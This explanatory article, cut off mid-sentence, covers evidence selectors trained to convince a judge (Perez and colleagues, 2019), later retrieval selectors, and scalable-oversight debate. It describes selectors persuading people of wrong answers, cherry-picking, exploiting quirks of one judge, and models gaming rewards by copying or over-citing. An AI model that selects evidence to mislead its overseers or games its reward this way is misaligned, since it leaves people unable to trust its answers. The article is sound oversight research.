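# Training models to select the evidence that convinces a judge, and the gap between convincing and correct

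## What is an evidence selector, and why reward it for convincing a judge?

An evidence selector is a machine-learning model that picks sentences from a text to support one answer to a question about that text. The judge, who may be a person or another model, sees these sentences instead of the full text and decides which answer to believe. During training, the selector gets a higher reward the more strongly the judge favours the answer it was supporting.

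Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a 300-page lease lets the tenant leave early, and the system answers yes and quotes three clauses. The person isn't going to read all 300 pages, so they have to judge the answer by those three clauses. Even if the quotes are accurate, a clause on page 212 could take away the right they grant, and the person couldn't tell that from the quotes alone.

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) turned this situation into a training problem in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, where they called their selectors "evidence agents". The source text is a passage split into sentences and paired with a multiple-choice question. Each answer option has its own selector, which must support that option, its assigned answer, whether or not it is right. The judge is a question-answering model that has already learned to pick answers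 from full passages. It receives only the selected sentences and gives a probability for every option. Here, a model's "belief" in an option means that probability, while a person's belief means the option they choose or the confidence they report.

### Four sentences about fire

One of the paper's examples uses a school exam passage about fire as friend and enemy, which covers cosy winter evenings and the burning of London, Moscow and Rome. Pupils have to complete the sentence "Many big fires are caused..." with "by cigarette", "by their own", "by dry grass" or "by people's carelessness", which is the correct answer. Four selectors, one for each option, each picked a sentence from the passage. *Evidence*, a small table that Ethan Perez posted online in September 2019, lists those sentences, and the right-hand column here adds each sentence's role in the passage.

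| Assigned answer | Sentence picked | Its place in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| by cigarette | "A lighted cigarette thrown on dry grass can start a fire." | An example of carelessness |
| on their own | "Sometimes, though, a fire can start on its own." | An exception, leading into the case of wet hay |
| by dry grass | "That's why farmers cut and store their hay when it's dry." | A precaution against fire |
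| by carelessness | "Many big fires are caused by people's carelessness." | The general statement |

Each sentence, shown alone, led both the judge model and people to choose the answer it was meant to support. Perez and colleagues report that people who read all four sentences together, without seeing the passage, chose carelessness. This is likely because one sentence answers the question in the question's own words, which makes "can start" and "sometimes" seem weak by comparison. This is a single example from an appendix, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how often.

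In the passage, wet hay rots and the rotting gives off heat, which can't escape, so the hay bursts into flames. Farmers store their hay dry to prevent this. The hay sentence persuaded people that dry grass causes big fires, even though it describes dryness as the way to prevent one. They misread it because "That's why" refers to earlier sentences they weren't shown.

A smaller oddity is that the online table's slightly shortened version of the passage puts the cigarette on the dry grass. In the original, the cigarette flies out of a car or train window, and a broken bottle lies on the dry grass.

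### Five properties of a quotation

"Good" evidence can mean at least five properties, and a quotation can have some of them without the others. Calling the carelessness sentence good evidence and the hay sentence bad evidence doesn't specify which of these properties each one has.

A quotation is genuine if its words appear in the source as quoted, which anyone can check with a text search. A selector that can only point at existing sentences always produces genuine quotations, but a model that types out its quotations can change the words. The shortened cigarette sentence would fail a strict check.

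A quotation is relevant if it bears on the question, and the hay sentence barely does. In another, worse example from Perez and colleagues, the question asks for a former name of Yueyang Tower, a landmark in China. The selectors for two of the wrong names found sentences that swayed the judge model, even though Perez and colleagues say those sentences were no evidence for the names.

Evidence is convincing if it raises the probability the judge gives to the assigned answer, so how convincing it is depends on the judge as well as the evidence. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) measures this by giving a language model a controversial yes-or-no question with two paragraphs, one on each side, and recording which paragraph the model's answer agrees with. A paragraph's score is the share of these comparisons it wins, counted over both orders of presentation, regardless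 of which side is true.

Evidence is sufficient if a careful reader could rightly conclude from it that the answer is correct. The carelessness sentence meets this standard, but the cigarette sentence doesn't, because it shows that a cigarette can start a fire without showing what starts most big ones. People still accepted it when they had no other evidence, which was perhaps reasonable, since they had to choose one of four options and even a weak hint was useful.

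Last, a selection is representative if it gives a fair picture of all the evidence in the text on the question. Cherry-picking violates this by including genuine evidence for one answer and leaving out genuine evidence against it. Representativeness is the hardest of the five properties to check, because only someone who knows the rest of the text can do it. A representative selection can also be insufficient, since a fair sample of sentences from a long story may not settle the question.

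### Why the reward is belief

The alternatives to rewarding a selector only for being convincing are worse than they first appear, even if that reward looks like an odd choice given all this.

One alternative is to have people mark the sentences that matter and train the selector to pick the same ones, but this is slow and expensive. Writing and validating the questions for *QuALITY*, a test of long-text reading (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), cost $9.10 per question, and that didn't include marking evidence. A second alternative is to reward the selector only when the judge ends up with the right answer. This needs an answer key, which doesn't exist in the cases that motivate the method, such as when nobody yet knows whether the tenant can leave early.

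Rewarding a selector according to the judge's belief avoids both obstacles, because a judge can give a number for any question, assigned answer and handful of sentences. Perez and colleagues point out that a selector can therefore learn from questions without labels, even if the judge learned from only a few labelled ones. The selector still depends on those labels indirectly, through the judge. The same scheme works with a human judge and with models that argue as well as quote. In an example from the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a person is 75% confident in answer A, so the model arguing for A gets a small positive reward and the model arguing for B gets a small negative one.

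The same feature that makes this reward convenient also makes it dangerous. If the hay sentence and the carelessness sentence raise the judge's probability of their assigned answers equally, they earn equal rewards. Of the five properties, the reward measures only convincingness, while genuineness comes from the format. Relevance and sufficiency affect the reward only as far as the judge requires them, and a judge who hasn't read the text can't check whether the evidence is representative.

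The judge may also be inaccurate. Perez and colleagues trained their selectors using the beliefs of a judge model that got 65.4% of questions right on one of their two exam collections, even with the full passage. Sometimes its belief had little to do with the evidence. In one example, when asked which of four statements about deserts was not true, the judge model picked "There aren't any living things in the deserts" whichever sentence it received as evidence. The answer was correct, but the model probably picked it because of its sweeping wording.

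Anyone who trains a selector this way is therefore betting that right answers are easier to support convincingly than wrong ones (a truth advantage), or that some further arrangement, such as a rival selector, can make them so.

### Where the idea came from

Perez and colleagues took inspiration from research on explaining what neural networks do. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a model to extract the few words of an input from which it could reach nearly the same prediction, such as the phrase about a beer's ruby colour behind a five-star rating for looks. They called such words sufficient, meaning enough for the model to repeat its own prediction, which is a much weaker standard than enough for a careful reader to be right. The selectors in the 2019 work instead look for support for whatever answer they are given, including answers the judge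 would never have given on its own, so the text they select is an argument for that answer rather than an explanation of the judge's prediction.

Researchers studying how to supervise AI systems had already examined advocacy before a judge. Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, tries to let a weaker or busier overseer judge the work of a more capable AI system, usually with help from AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe the challenge as combining humans and AI to supervise systems that surpass human experts. Such oversight is needed because common training methods depend on people judging outputs accurately, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that their feedback may become unreliable once models start to outperform them.

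Debate, one proposed method, is a zero-sum game in which two models take turns making short statements for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based the proposal on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and noted that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent, and the judge has to decide after hearing only that side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) treats consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method that uses people's ratings of a model's outputs to train it.

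In these terms, a lone selector is a consultant that may only quote, and the four selectors of the fire passage are debaters under the same restriction. The debate proposal includes a similar set-up for questions about material too large for the judge, such as a web page or an enormous image. Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of the material (single pixels, in their own experiment), on the condition that the revealed parts cannot be lies. This condition demands genuineness, the only one of the five properties they wrote into the rules. They left the other four to the contest between the debaters. Researchers are still studying how well a contest secures those properties. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on consultancy when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

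### The reading tests

Experiments on selectors need questions with more than one defensible answer, so that a selector arguing for a wrong answer can find evidence for it. In preliminary trials on SQuAD, a dataset in which every answer is a phrase from the passage, Perez and colleagues found that their selectors could convince the judge only of the correct answer. So they switched to multiple-choice exams, where teachers write the wrong options to be plausible.

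The larger of their two collections, and the source of the fire passage, is *RACE*, which Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) assembled from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. The collection has 27,933 passages, averaging about 322 words, and 97,687 questions with four options each. Crowdworkers sorted a sample of 500 questions and found that about a quarter required combining several sentences and 5.8% had no answer or no unique one, so the answer key is not fully reliable.

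*DREAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) is a smaller dataset of 6,444 dialogues from English exams, with 10,197 questions that each have three options. The dialogues average only about 86 words and punctuation marks, but roughly 85% of the questions need more than one sentence to answer. In one dialogue, a woman mentions that tomorrow is Christmas Day and a man replies that his birthday is in two days. Together the two remarks show that his birthday is 26 December, but neither is enough alone. A selector assigned the answer 25 December could still quote the remark about Christmas and look quite persuasive. If an experiment shows the judge only one sentence, then on most DREAM questions that sentence can't be sufficient evidence for any answer, right or wrong.

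QuALITY has the longest texts, averaging 5,159 tokens (words and punctuation marks, counted separately). Of its 381 texts, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. Pang and colleagues hired writers to read each text in full and write four-option questions about it, and 6,737 questions passed checking. They then gave other people 45 seconds per question, enough to skim the text or search for a keyword. On half of the questions, most of these readers chose a wrong answer, while readers without a time limit scored 93.5% overall.

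The best model in the 2021 paper scored only 55.4%, partly because models then could not take in so much text at once. Models no longer have that limit, but an experimenter can still create the gap in knowledge between someone who has read the story and someone who hasn't by giving the text only to the selector. The selector's reward doesn't depend on the answer key, so the experimenter can use the key afterwards to check whether a convinced judge was also right.

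## How is a selector trained to find the most convincing passages?

Perez and colleagues first trained the judge on full passages, with an answer key, to put as much probability as possible on the correct option. They then kept the judge fixed and trained the selector using only the judge's outputs.

A selector with assigned answer $i$ has to find the set of sentences that pushes the judge's probability of $i$ as high as it will go:

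$$E^{*}(i)=\underset{E\subseteq S}{\arg\max}\; p(i\mid E,Q,A)$$

Here $S$ is the passage as a list of sentences, $Q$ is the question, and $A$ is the list of options. $p(i\mid E,Q,A)$ is the probability the judge gives option $i$ when it reads the evidence $E$ instead of the passage. The formula does not include the correct answer.

### Adding one sentence at a time

Solving this exactly means trying every possible set of sentences. A passage of 18 sentences, about the average for RACE, has 262,144 possible sets. If the 300-page lease has 6,000 sentences, there are about 36 billion ways to pick just three.

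Perez and colleagues therefore let the selector build its evidence greedily, one sentence at a time:

$$e_t=\underset{1\le e\le |S|}{\arg\max}\; p(i\mid \{S(e)\}\cup E_{t-1},Q,A)$$

At step $t$ the selector tries each sentence $S(e)$ together with the evidence $E_{t-1}$ it has already collected (none at the start) and keeps the sentence that leads the judge to give the selector's answer the highest probability. Picking $T$ sentences from $m$ takes at most $T\times m$ queries to the judge, which is 54 for three sentences from an 18-sentence passage and 18,000 for three from the lease. The judge scores all the options at once, so all four selectors can share the 18 queries of the first step. A selector may also pick a sentence it already has, which changes nothing, so the probability can't fall after the first pick.

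If the selector may show only one sentence, greedy search always finds the best one. With two or more, it can miss the best set, because some sentences do little to convince the judge unless shown with another. In the DREAM dialogue about a man's birthday, two remarks together place it on 26 December. Suppose he also says he was born just after Christmas, the options are 25, 26 and 27 December, and the selector must support 26 December with two remarks. The extra remark, the options and all the probabilities below are invented for this example.

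| Evidence the judge reads | Probability of 26 December |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 |
| Tomorrow is Christmas Day | 0.30 |
| Birthday in two days | 0.35 |
| Born just after Christmas | 0.50 |
| Born just after Christmas + tomorrow is Christmas Day | 0.50 |
| Born just after Christmas + birthday in two days | 0.55 |
| Tomorrow is Christmas Day + birthday in two days | 0.95 |

Greedy search starts with "born just after Christmas", which rules out the 25th, then adds the remark that helps most alongside it and stops at a probability of 0.55. The best pair reaches 0.95, but neither of its remarks looks worth picking alone, and the one about Christmas Day lowers the probability when it comes first. A third pick would complete the best pair here, since only one remark is left. In a long text, the selector may always find another mildly helpful sentence to pick first.

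### Querying the judge or predicting it

The simplest selector, which Perez and colleagues call a search agent, searches for the most convincing passages every time someone asks a question. It needs access to the judge each time, and it finds whatever sways that particular judge, including sentences that do so for no good reason.

Their alternative, the learned agent, is a network that predicts how the judge would react. It reads the passage, question and options together and outputs one number per sentence, and the sentence with the highest number becomes the evidence. The network is BERT-base, a 12-layer pretrained language model from 2018. This approach matters more when the judge is a person, because asking someone 18 near-identical questions to choose one sentence is impractical.

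A single network selects evidence for all the answer options, and a yes-or-no flag marks the option it should support. The network turns the flag into two lists of numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and uses them to rescale and shift its internal features $f$ at every position in the text, giving $\gamma f+\beta$. It can then rank the sentences in the same passage differently for each assigned answer.

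Perez and colleagues tried three things for the network to predict:

| Training target | What the network predicts for each sentence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Whether the search agent would pick it | Cross-entropy |
| $p(i)$ | The judge's probability of the assigned answer with the sentence added | Mean squared error |
| $\Delta p(i)$ | How much adding the sentence changes that probability | Mean squared error |

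Cross-entropy penalises the network for putting low probability on the sentence that the search agent picked. The penalty is the same whether that sentence beat the next best by 0.26 to 0.25 or by 0.95 to 0.25. Mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores, takes the margin into account. Learned agents were better at predicting the search agent's pick when the picked sentence had a large effect on the judge.

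At the first step, $\Delta p(i)$ is $p(i)$ minus the judge's probability with no evidence, which is the same for every sentence. Perfect predictors of $p(i)$ and $\Delta p(i)$ would therefore rank the sentences identically at this step, so any difference in practice comes from which quantity is easier to learn.

Perez and colleagues also simplified training by using only the judge's first-step responses, and they used the resulting ranking for every later pick. This let them compute all the training targets in advance. At about 18 sentences per passage, RACE's 97,687 questions require around 1.8 million judge queries, made only once. However, a learned agent's second pick is the runner-up in that ranking, chosen without regard to the first, so the agent may well pick two sentences with the same meaning.

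None of the three targets needs an answer label, because all of them come from the judge's output. In one experiment, Perez and colleagues trained a judge on only the shorter RACE passages, roughly a tenth of the data, and then trained the selector on all of RACE with the labels removed. They stopped training a selector when its prediction error stopped improving, because a selector doesn't predict which answer is correct and so has no accuracy to measure. This training in effect rewards persuasion, but the 2019 selectors didn't use reinforcement learning; the learned ones were trained to reproduce the judge's recorded reactions.

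As one would expect, a learned agent is slightly worse than a search agent at convincing the judge they both target. On RACE, however, its evidence swayed people slightly more often than evidence from a direct search of the same judge. Its evidence also carried over better to other judge models. Perez and colleagues suggest that a direct search can pick a sentence that happens to have an unusually strong effect on one judge, and that a network has trouble predicting such effects. The learned agent's errors would then filter out some of the worst evidence. This is plausible but not certain, especially as the advantage with people didn't appear on DREAM, which had much less training data.

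### The judges

The selectors had five judges to convince. The table gives each judge's accuracy when it could read the whole passage.

| Judge | How it scores an option | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| TF-IDF, question and answer | Word overlap between the text and the question plus the option | 32.6% | 44.4% |
| TF-IDF, answer only | Word overlap between the text and the option | 31.6% | 44.5% |
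| fastText, answer only | Similarity of average word meaning between the text and the option | 30.4% | 38.4% |
| BERT-base | Trained reading model, 12 layers | 65.4% | 61.0% |
| BERT-large | Trained reading model, 24 layers | 69.4% | 64.9% |
| Human ceiling | | 94.5% | 98.6% |

TF-IDF counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. FastText represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, and averages the lists over the text. Neither judge can evaluate an argument, so a selector trained to convince one of them picks the sentence that most resembles the answer. For the answer "by cigarette", the TF-IDF judge will probably score the sentence about a lighted cigarette highest.

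The BERT judges have a limited ability to read. They take the text, question and option together and produce a score, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores of all the options into probabilities that add up to one. But BERT-large is 25 points below the human ceiling on RACE. The judges were also trained on whole passages and then used to score single sentences, which were rare in their training, and accuracy on full passages doesn't measure how well they do this. Their probabilities for single sentences are rough estimates at best, yet these are the selector's target.

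### When the right answer becomes the reward

Most later work trains selectors for a different purpose, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine fetches documents and a language model, the reader, answers a question from them. Much of the fetched text is useless, so a selector that passes on only the useful parts can save money and sometimes improve the answer. The reader takes the place of the judge, but the selector no longer has an assigned answer, and its reward depends on whether the reader answers correctly.

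How much selection helps depends on the reader. *How Does Knowledge Selection Help Retrieval Augmented Generation?* (Li and Ouyang, 2024) mixed relevant and irrelevant sentences in controlled proportions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.78 for word overlap with the right answer when it received all the sentences and 0.83 when it received only the relevant ones. The weaker Mistral 7B went from 0.15 to 0.63, and it did worse with all the sentences than with no documents. Stronger readers gain less from selection, and for them it matters more that selection keeps every relevant sentence. A person checking an AI system's answer is in a different position, because people run out of time long before a model does.

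Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an extractor called EviOmni (*Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for the same question, each output gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. EviOmni receives a question with five Wikipedia passages and writes its reasoning about them, then the evidence, then an answer.

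The difficulty is to score the evidence separately from the rest. Zhao and colleagues do this by hiding text. The model answers once from the evidence alone, once from the passages and the reasoning with the evidence hidden, and once from everything. The answer reward is the average word overlap between these three answers and the known right answer, and the total reward is

$$R = 0.8\,R_{\text{answer}}+0.1\,R_{\text{length}}+0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

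The length reward is higher when the evidence is short and when the reasoning is long compared with the evidence. Evidence gets full marks for shortness once it is at most a tenth as long as the passages. The format reward is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 otherwise.

Training then subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues noticed that this can magnify noise. For example, two outputs with rewards of 0.49 and 0.51 become −1 and +1. They keep the divisor from dropping below 0.1, which turns the same pair into −0.1 and +0.1.

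These results are for the smaller of their two models, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only on Natural Questions. Each result is the percentage of answers that exactly match the right one.

| Test | No passages | All passages | EviOmni's evidence | Passages are longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 13.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 | 38 |
| TriviaQA | 29.1 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 39 |
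| HotpotQA | 12.4 | 19.2 | 20.5 | 33 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 18.7 | 32.4 | 38.8 | 42 |
| MuSiQue | 1.8 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 97 |

EviOmni keeps nearly the same accuracy with a fortieth of the text, which is impressive. Its gains on the last two tests, where answers require combining several facts, are harder to interpret. EviOmni writes its evidence rather than selecting sentences from the text, so the evidence can contain conclusions the model has already drawn. Some of the improvement probably comes from the extractor solving the question and passing on the solution. An untrained version of the method that also reasons before it extracts scored 37.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, close to EviOmni's 38.8. Writing the evidence is fine for a reader that only wants the right answer, but someone who wants to check the answer loses the guarantee that the quotations are genuine.

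Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2026), in *EffComp*, went back to pointing. Their selector, a BERT-style model like those of 2019, marks every sentence as keep or discard in a single pass. If $\tau$ is the share of the text it keeps, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}\alpha+(1-\alpha)(1-\tau) & \text{if the reader is right}\\ -(1-\alpha)(1-\tau) & \text{if the reader is wrong}\end{cases}$$

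If $\alpha$ is 0.9, for example, a right answer scores 0.9975 when the selector keeps a fortieth of the text and 0.9 when it keeps everything. A wrong answer scores −0.0975 with a fortieth of the text and 0 with all of it. When every attempt at a question fails, the attempt that kept the most text scores best, so the selector learns to cut less. On HotpotQA, the reader answered 36.3% of questions correctly with a fortieth of the text, compared with 34.6% with all 30 documents. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, selection lowered accuracy from 29.1% to 25.0%.

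This reward applies to the whole selection at once, so it avoids the greedy trap if some attempt happens to include both halves of a good pair. *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) addresses the trap directly. Its model reads a long text and builds a collection of evidence by adding, linking and dropping pieces. A separate, fixed model measures how surprising the right answer is given the collection so far, and each action is rewarded by how much it reduces that surprise. In the birthday example, adding the remark about Christmas Day first would receive about −0.09 on this scale, although the best pair needs it. *MAVEN* therefore adds a second reward at the end, equal to the value the final collection would lose without the added piece. For the Christmas remark, paired with "birthday in two days", this second reward is about 0.90.

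With this training, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved from 43.7% to 48.8% on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long texts, while rewarding only correct final answers left it at 43.5%. The method's main limitation, which Gao and Marttinen acknowledge, is that it needs known answers during training.

*Rethinking the Reranker* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a selector to find documents that give the reader useful practice, rather than the most convincing ones. One part of its reward is highest for documents from which the reader answers correctly about half the time, and zero for documents from which the reader always answers correctly. The method trains the selector and reader in alternating rounds, then discards the selector. On seven tests, a Qwen 2.5 reader with 7 billion parameters averaged 39.1% after three rounds, compared with 31.8% after ordinary training on retrieved documents.

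Capable models can also choose evidence without special training. In *SEEDS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a search agent sees short previews of ten documents and decides which to open. Prompting an existing reasoning model is enough for this, and training is optional.

### What each reward can and can't teach

If the assigned answer is always the correct one, the 2019 objective is nearly the same as Gao and Marttinen's reward. Rewards for the judge's belief and rewards for right answers therefore differ less in what they measure than in which answers the selector is trained on. A third option is to reward human approval, with people rating the evidence or the answer that comes with it.

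| Reward | What it requires | What the selector learns to find | What the reward misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an assigned answer | A judge | The strongest case for any answer | Whether the answer is true |
| Agreement with a known right answer | A reader and an answer key | Text that leads the reader to the right answer | Whether the text justifies the answer |
| Human approval | People's ratings | Evidence that people like | Whatever the raters can't see |

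Only the reward for belief trains a selector to support every answer, right or wrong. This skill is needed to set up rival selectors and to find out whether wrong answers are harder to support, but it can also be used for propaganda.

The closest modern relative is a method for citations. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, have a language model answer from a long text and cite sentences for each statement it makes. The reward for citing sentences $E$ in support of statement $r$, with $C$ as the full text, is

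$$\log p(r\mid E)-\log p(r\mid C\setminus E)$$

The reward is high if the model would still make the statement after reading only the cited sentences, and would be unlikely to make it after reading everything except those sentences. Calculating it requires no labels. Chuang and colleagues used this reward to train a model that had already been trained to cite, and raised its combined score for citation completeness and precision from 73.8 to 79.1. The reward slightly favours long citations, so a model can increase it by citing more text. In one test, a model trained without a correction for length cited so much that its score fell below its starting value.

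Here the model writes the statement itself, so the method doesn't deliberately assign false answers. But when the model is mistaken, the reward favours the best citations for the mistake. Moving a sentence that counts against the statement into the citation tends to lower the first term of the formula and raise the second, so the highest reward usually goes to a citation that includes all the supporting sentences and none of the opposing ones. Citations normally include only support, but selecting evidence this way also fits the definition of cherry-picking.

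Rewarding the selector for right answers has the advantage that it no longer practices defending falsehoods. But the reader may already know the answer, in which case any evidence that doesn't actively mislead it earns the full reward. A 7-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues trained to answer without passages got 25% of Natural Questions and 47% of TriviaQA right. Tungsununtham and colleagues remove questions the reader can answer without evidence from training, because otherwise the selector would learn to discard everything. Even then, a hint that happens to tip the reader toward the right answer earns the same reward as evidence that proves it.

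Once such a selector no longer has an answer key, it has to infer from the text which answer to support. If it infers the wrong answer, it will probably select evidence for it as skilfully as it learned to do for right ones, and the person reading the evidence will get no warning.

Rewarding a model for writing what its source supports would do little to close the gap between convincing and correct. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested that reward on models that write long answers from retrieved passages. In one model, the share of supported sentences rose from 87% to 99%, while the answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and the proportion of text copied from the passages nearly doubled. The share of answers that contained the right short answer fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. Copied sentences almost always count as supported, so copying was the easy way to earn the reward.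 A selector that can only quote would get nearly the full reward from the start, whichever sentences it picked, and so would learn almost nothing.

A person can object to evidence for being irrelevant, too weak or one-sided, so human approval could in principle discourage all three faults. In ordinary conditions, it may not matter much where the feedback comes from. *EvoRAG* (2026) uses feedback on answers to improve a question-answering system, and compared feedback from a language model, known answers, and satisfaction ratings from ten PhD students. Accuracy differed by only 0.75% on average. That's reassuring for everyday questions, but the system wasn't trying to persuade anyone of an assigned answer, and the comparison is weak evidence about questions that raters can't check.

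The ratings depend heavily on what the raters read. If they read the whole source, they can reward a fair selection, but the selector saves them no work, so there will be few ratings. If they see only the selected sentences, their approval mostly reflects how convincing they found those sentences, much like the judge's belief, along with a preference for clear and confident writing. Developers usually supplement a small number of ratings by training a reward model to predict them, much as the learned agents of 2019 predicted their judge's responses. The selector then learns to choose passages that get high predicted ratings.

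## Is it easier to find convincing evidence for a right answer than for a wrong one?

Perez and colleagues tested this on people. They took 100 test questions from RACE and 100 from DREAM, and each selector picked one sentence for every answer option, right or wrong. For each sentence, five people answered the question after seeing only the question, the options and that sentence. The researchers counted how often people chose the answer the sentence was picked to support.

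On RACE, the best selector was trained to predict the judge model's probability of the assigned answer. Its sentences convinced people of that answer 74.6% of the time when it was right and 31.1% of the time when it was wrong. Most of this gap existed before people read any of the sentences. People who saw only the question and the options chose the right answer 52.5% of the time, about twice the rate of blind guessing, and any given wrong answer 15.8% of the time. The wording of exam questions often gives the answer away, and people also have some knowledge of topics such as fires and deserts.

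Seeing what the sentence itself contributed requires comparing each figure with its own starting point. The table shows this comparison for the same selector on both collections.

| Assigned answer | No sentence | One selected sentence | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, right | 52.5% | 74.6% | +22.1 | 2.7 |
| RACE, wrong | 15.8% | 31.1% | +15.3 | 2.4 |
| DREAM, right | 43.3% | 77.3% | +34.0 | 4.5 |
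| DREAM, wrong | 28.4% | 36.3% | +7.9 | 1.4 |

The odds of an answer are the chance that people choose it divided by the chance that they don't, so 52.5% means odds of about 1.1 to 1 and 74.6% means about 2.9 to 1. Odds suit this comparison because a piece of evidence multiplies an ideal reasoner's odds by the same factor whatever those odds were before, while the change in percentage points depends on the starting probability. By this measure, a selected sentence helped right answers barely more than wrong ones on RACE, but much more on DREAM.

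These odds come from averages over many questions, so the effect on single questions could be much stronger than the table suggests. Suppose there are only two questions, and that without evidence people choose the right answer 95% of the time on one and 10% of the time on the other, which averages 52.5%. If a good sentence multiplies the odds of choosing the right answer by nine on both, the easy question rises to 99.4% and the hard one to 50%. The average rises to 74.7%, and the odds computed from the two averages grow only 2.7-fold. The size of this understatement could also differ between right and wrong answers. With 100 questions, the difference between 2.7 and 2.4 could also be chance. The difference on DREAM is probably too large for averaging or chance to explain.

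Every answer option had a selector, so three-quarters of the sentences people saw on RACE supported a wrong answer, as did two-thirds on DREAM. When people chose the answer their sentence supported, they were right only 44% of the time on RACE, compared with 52.5% for people who saw no evidence. On DREAM, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 43.3% without evidence. The 44% and 52% leave out people who chose a different answer, so they aren't the accuracy of everyone who saw a sentence. If answers are assigned to selectors at random, then, an answer on RACE is less likely to be right when a selected sentence convinced the reader of it than when the reader picked it without evidence.

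It isn't clear why DREAM is so different. Its dialogues have about 12 sentences, compared with 18 for the RACE passages in this test, so a selector supporting a wrong answer has fewer to choose from. The wrong options may also be less related to the text. One sentence can't settle most DREAM questions, so many of the people who chose the right answer there were convinced by insufficient evidence.

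### Better selectors, better cases for wrong answers

Perez and colleagues ran the same test with cruder selectors and with three people who each chose the strongest sentence for every option. Each figure is the percentage of times readers chose the assigned answer.

| Who or what picked the sentence | RACE, right | RACE, wrong | DREAM, right | DREAM, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no sentence) | 52.5 | 15.8 | 43.3 | 28.4 |
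| Word similarity (fastText) | 74.2 | 24.7 | 75.6 | 24.5 |
| Direct search, BERT-base judge | 68.4 | 28.4 | 82.5 | 34.6 |
| Direct search, BERT-large judge | 71.0 | 29.9 | 79.4 | 38.7 |
| Learned selector | 74.6 | 31.1 | 77.3 | 36.3 |
| People | 75.1 | 30.4 | 84.9 | 33.5 |

The learned selector was about as persuasive as the human pickers. Over all answer options, it won 42.0% of the time on RACE and 50.0% on DREAM, while the human pickers won 41.6% and 50.7%.

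Surprisingly, fastText, which only matches words, did about as well as anything else for right answers on RACE. It did much worse for wrong answers, and on DREAM people were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer after seeing its sentences than after seeing nothing. The learned selector beat fastText by 0.4 points for right answers and 6.4 for wrong ones on RACE, and by 1.7 and 11.8 on DREAM.

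The best sentence for a right answer may often be easy to find because it nearly restates the answer, as the carelessness sentence did, while building a case for a wrong answer may take some understanding of what a reader might infer. If so, the truth advantage should tend to shrink as selectors improve. The pattern on RACE may partly reflect a ceiling, though, since people who read whole passages chose the right answer only 82.3% of the time, which left little room for a selector already at 74% to improve. DREAM left more room, since readers of the whole dialogue scored 93.0%, and human pickers there beat fastText by about 9 points for both right and wrong answers. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from small models from 2019.

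### From one judge to another

Evidence that convinced only the judge a selector was trained on would be of little use and little danger, so Perez and colleagues showed each selector's sentences to all the model judges, this time on the full RACE test set. Every selector got every judge to choose the assigned answer more often than the 25% expected by chance. The learned selector was again the most widely convincing, and judges it had never trained on chose its assigned answer more than 46% of the time.

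Each selector was still most convincing to its own target judge, and judges of similar design tended to accept similar sentences. So the selectors learned something general about what supports an answer and something specific to their target judge.

Selecting sentences for effects specific to one judge can make them less convincing to people. On RACE, sentences found by direct search against the BERT-base judge convinced people 38.4% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those chosen by the learned selector. The selector's prediction errors may have filtered out sentences that worked only on that judge. In support of this, Perez and colleagues found that the selector predicted the search result best when the sentence had a strong effect on the judge, and that such sentences tended to convince people too.

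The success rate rose for both right and wrong answers, from 68.4% to 74.6% for right answers and from 28.4% to 31.1% for wrong ones. Measured in odds, the gain was larger for right answers.

Model judges could also be far easier to manipulate than people. In one DREAM dialogue, a man imagines machines that copy human beings, and the question is what the two speakers are talking about. The options are computers in the future, people's imagination, and possible changes in the future, which is the correct answer. For each option, whether right or wrong, direct search found a single sentence that made the BERT-large judge more than 99% confident in it.

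### What language models find convincing

The judge models of 2019 are obsolete, but model judges are more common than ever. A large language model acts as a judge when it answers a question from conflicting web pages, and a selector rewarded by such a model will learn to pick whatever evidence the model responds to.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) studied this question with GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models based on LLaMA-2. The researchers collected controversial questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and took real paragraphs for each side from Google results. This left 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs for LLaMA-2. They checked which features of a paragraph correlated with persuading the model. Reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary made no difference, and tone made little. Closeness in meaning to the question correlated strongly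 with persuasion for every model except GPT-4.

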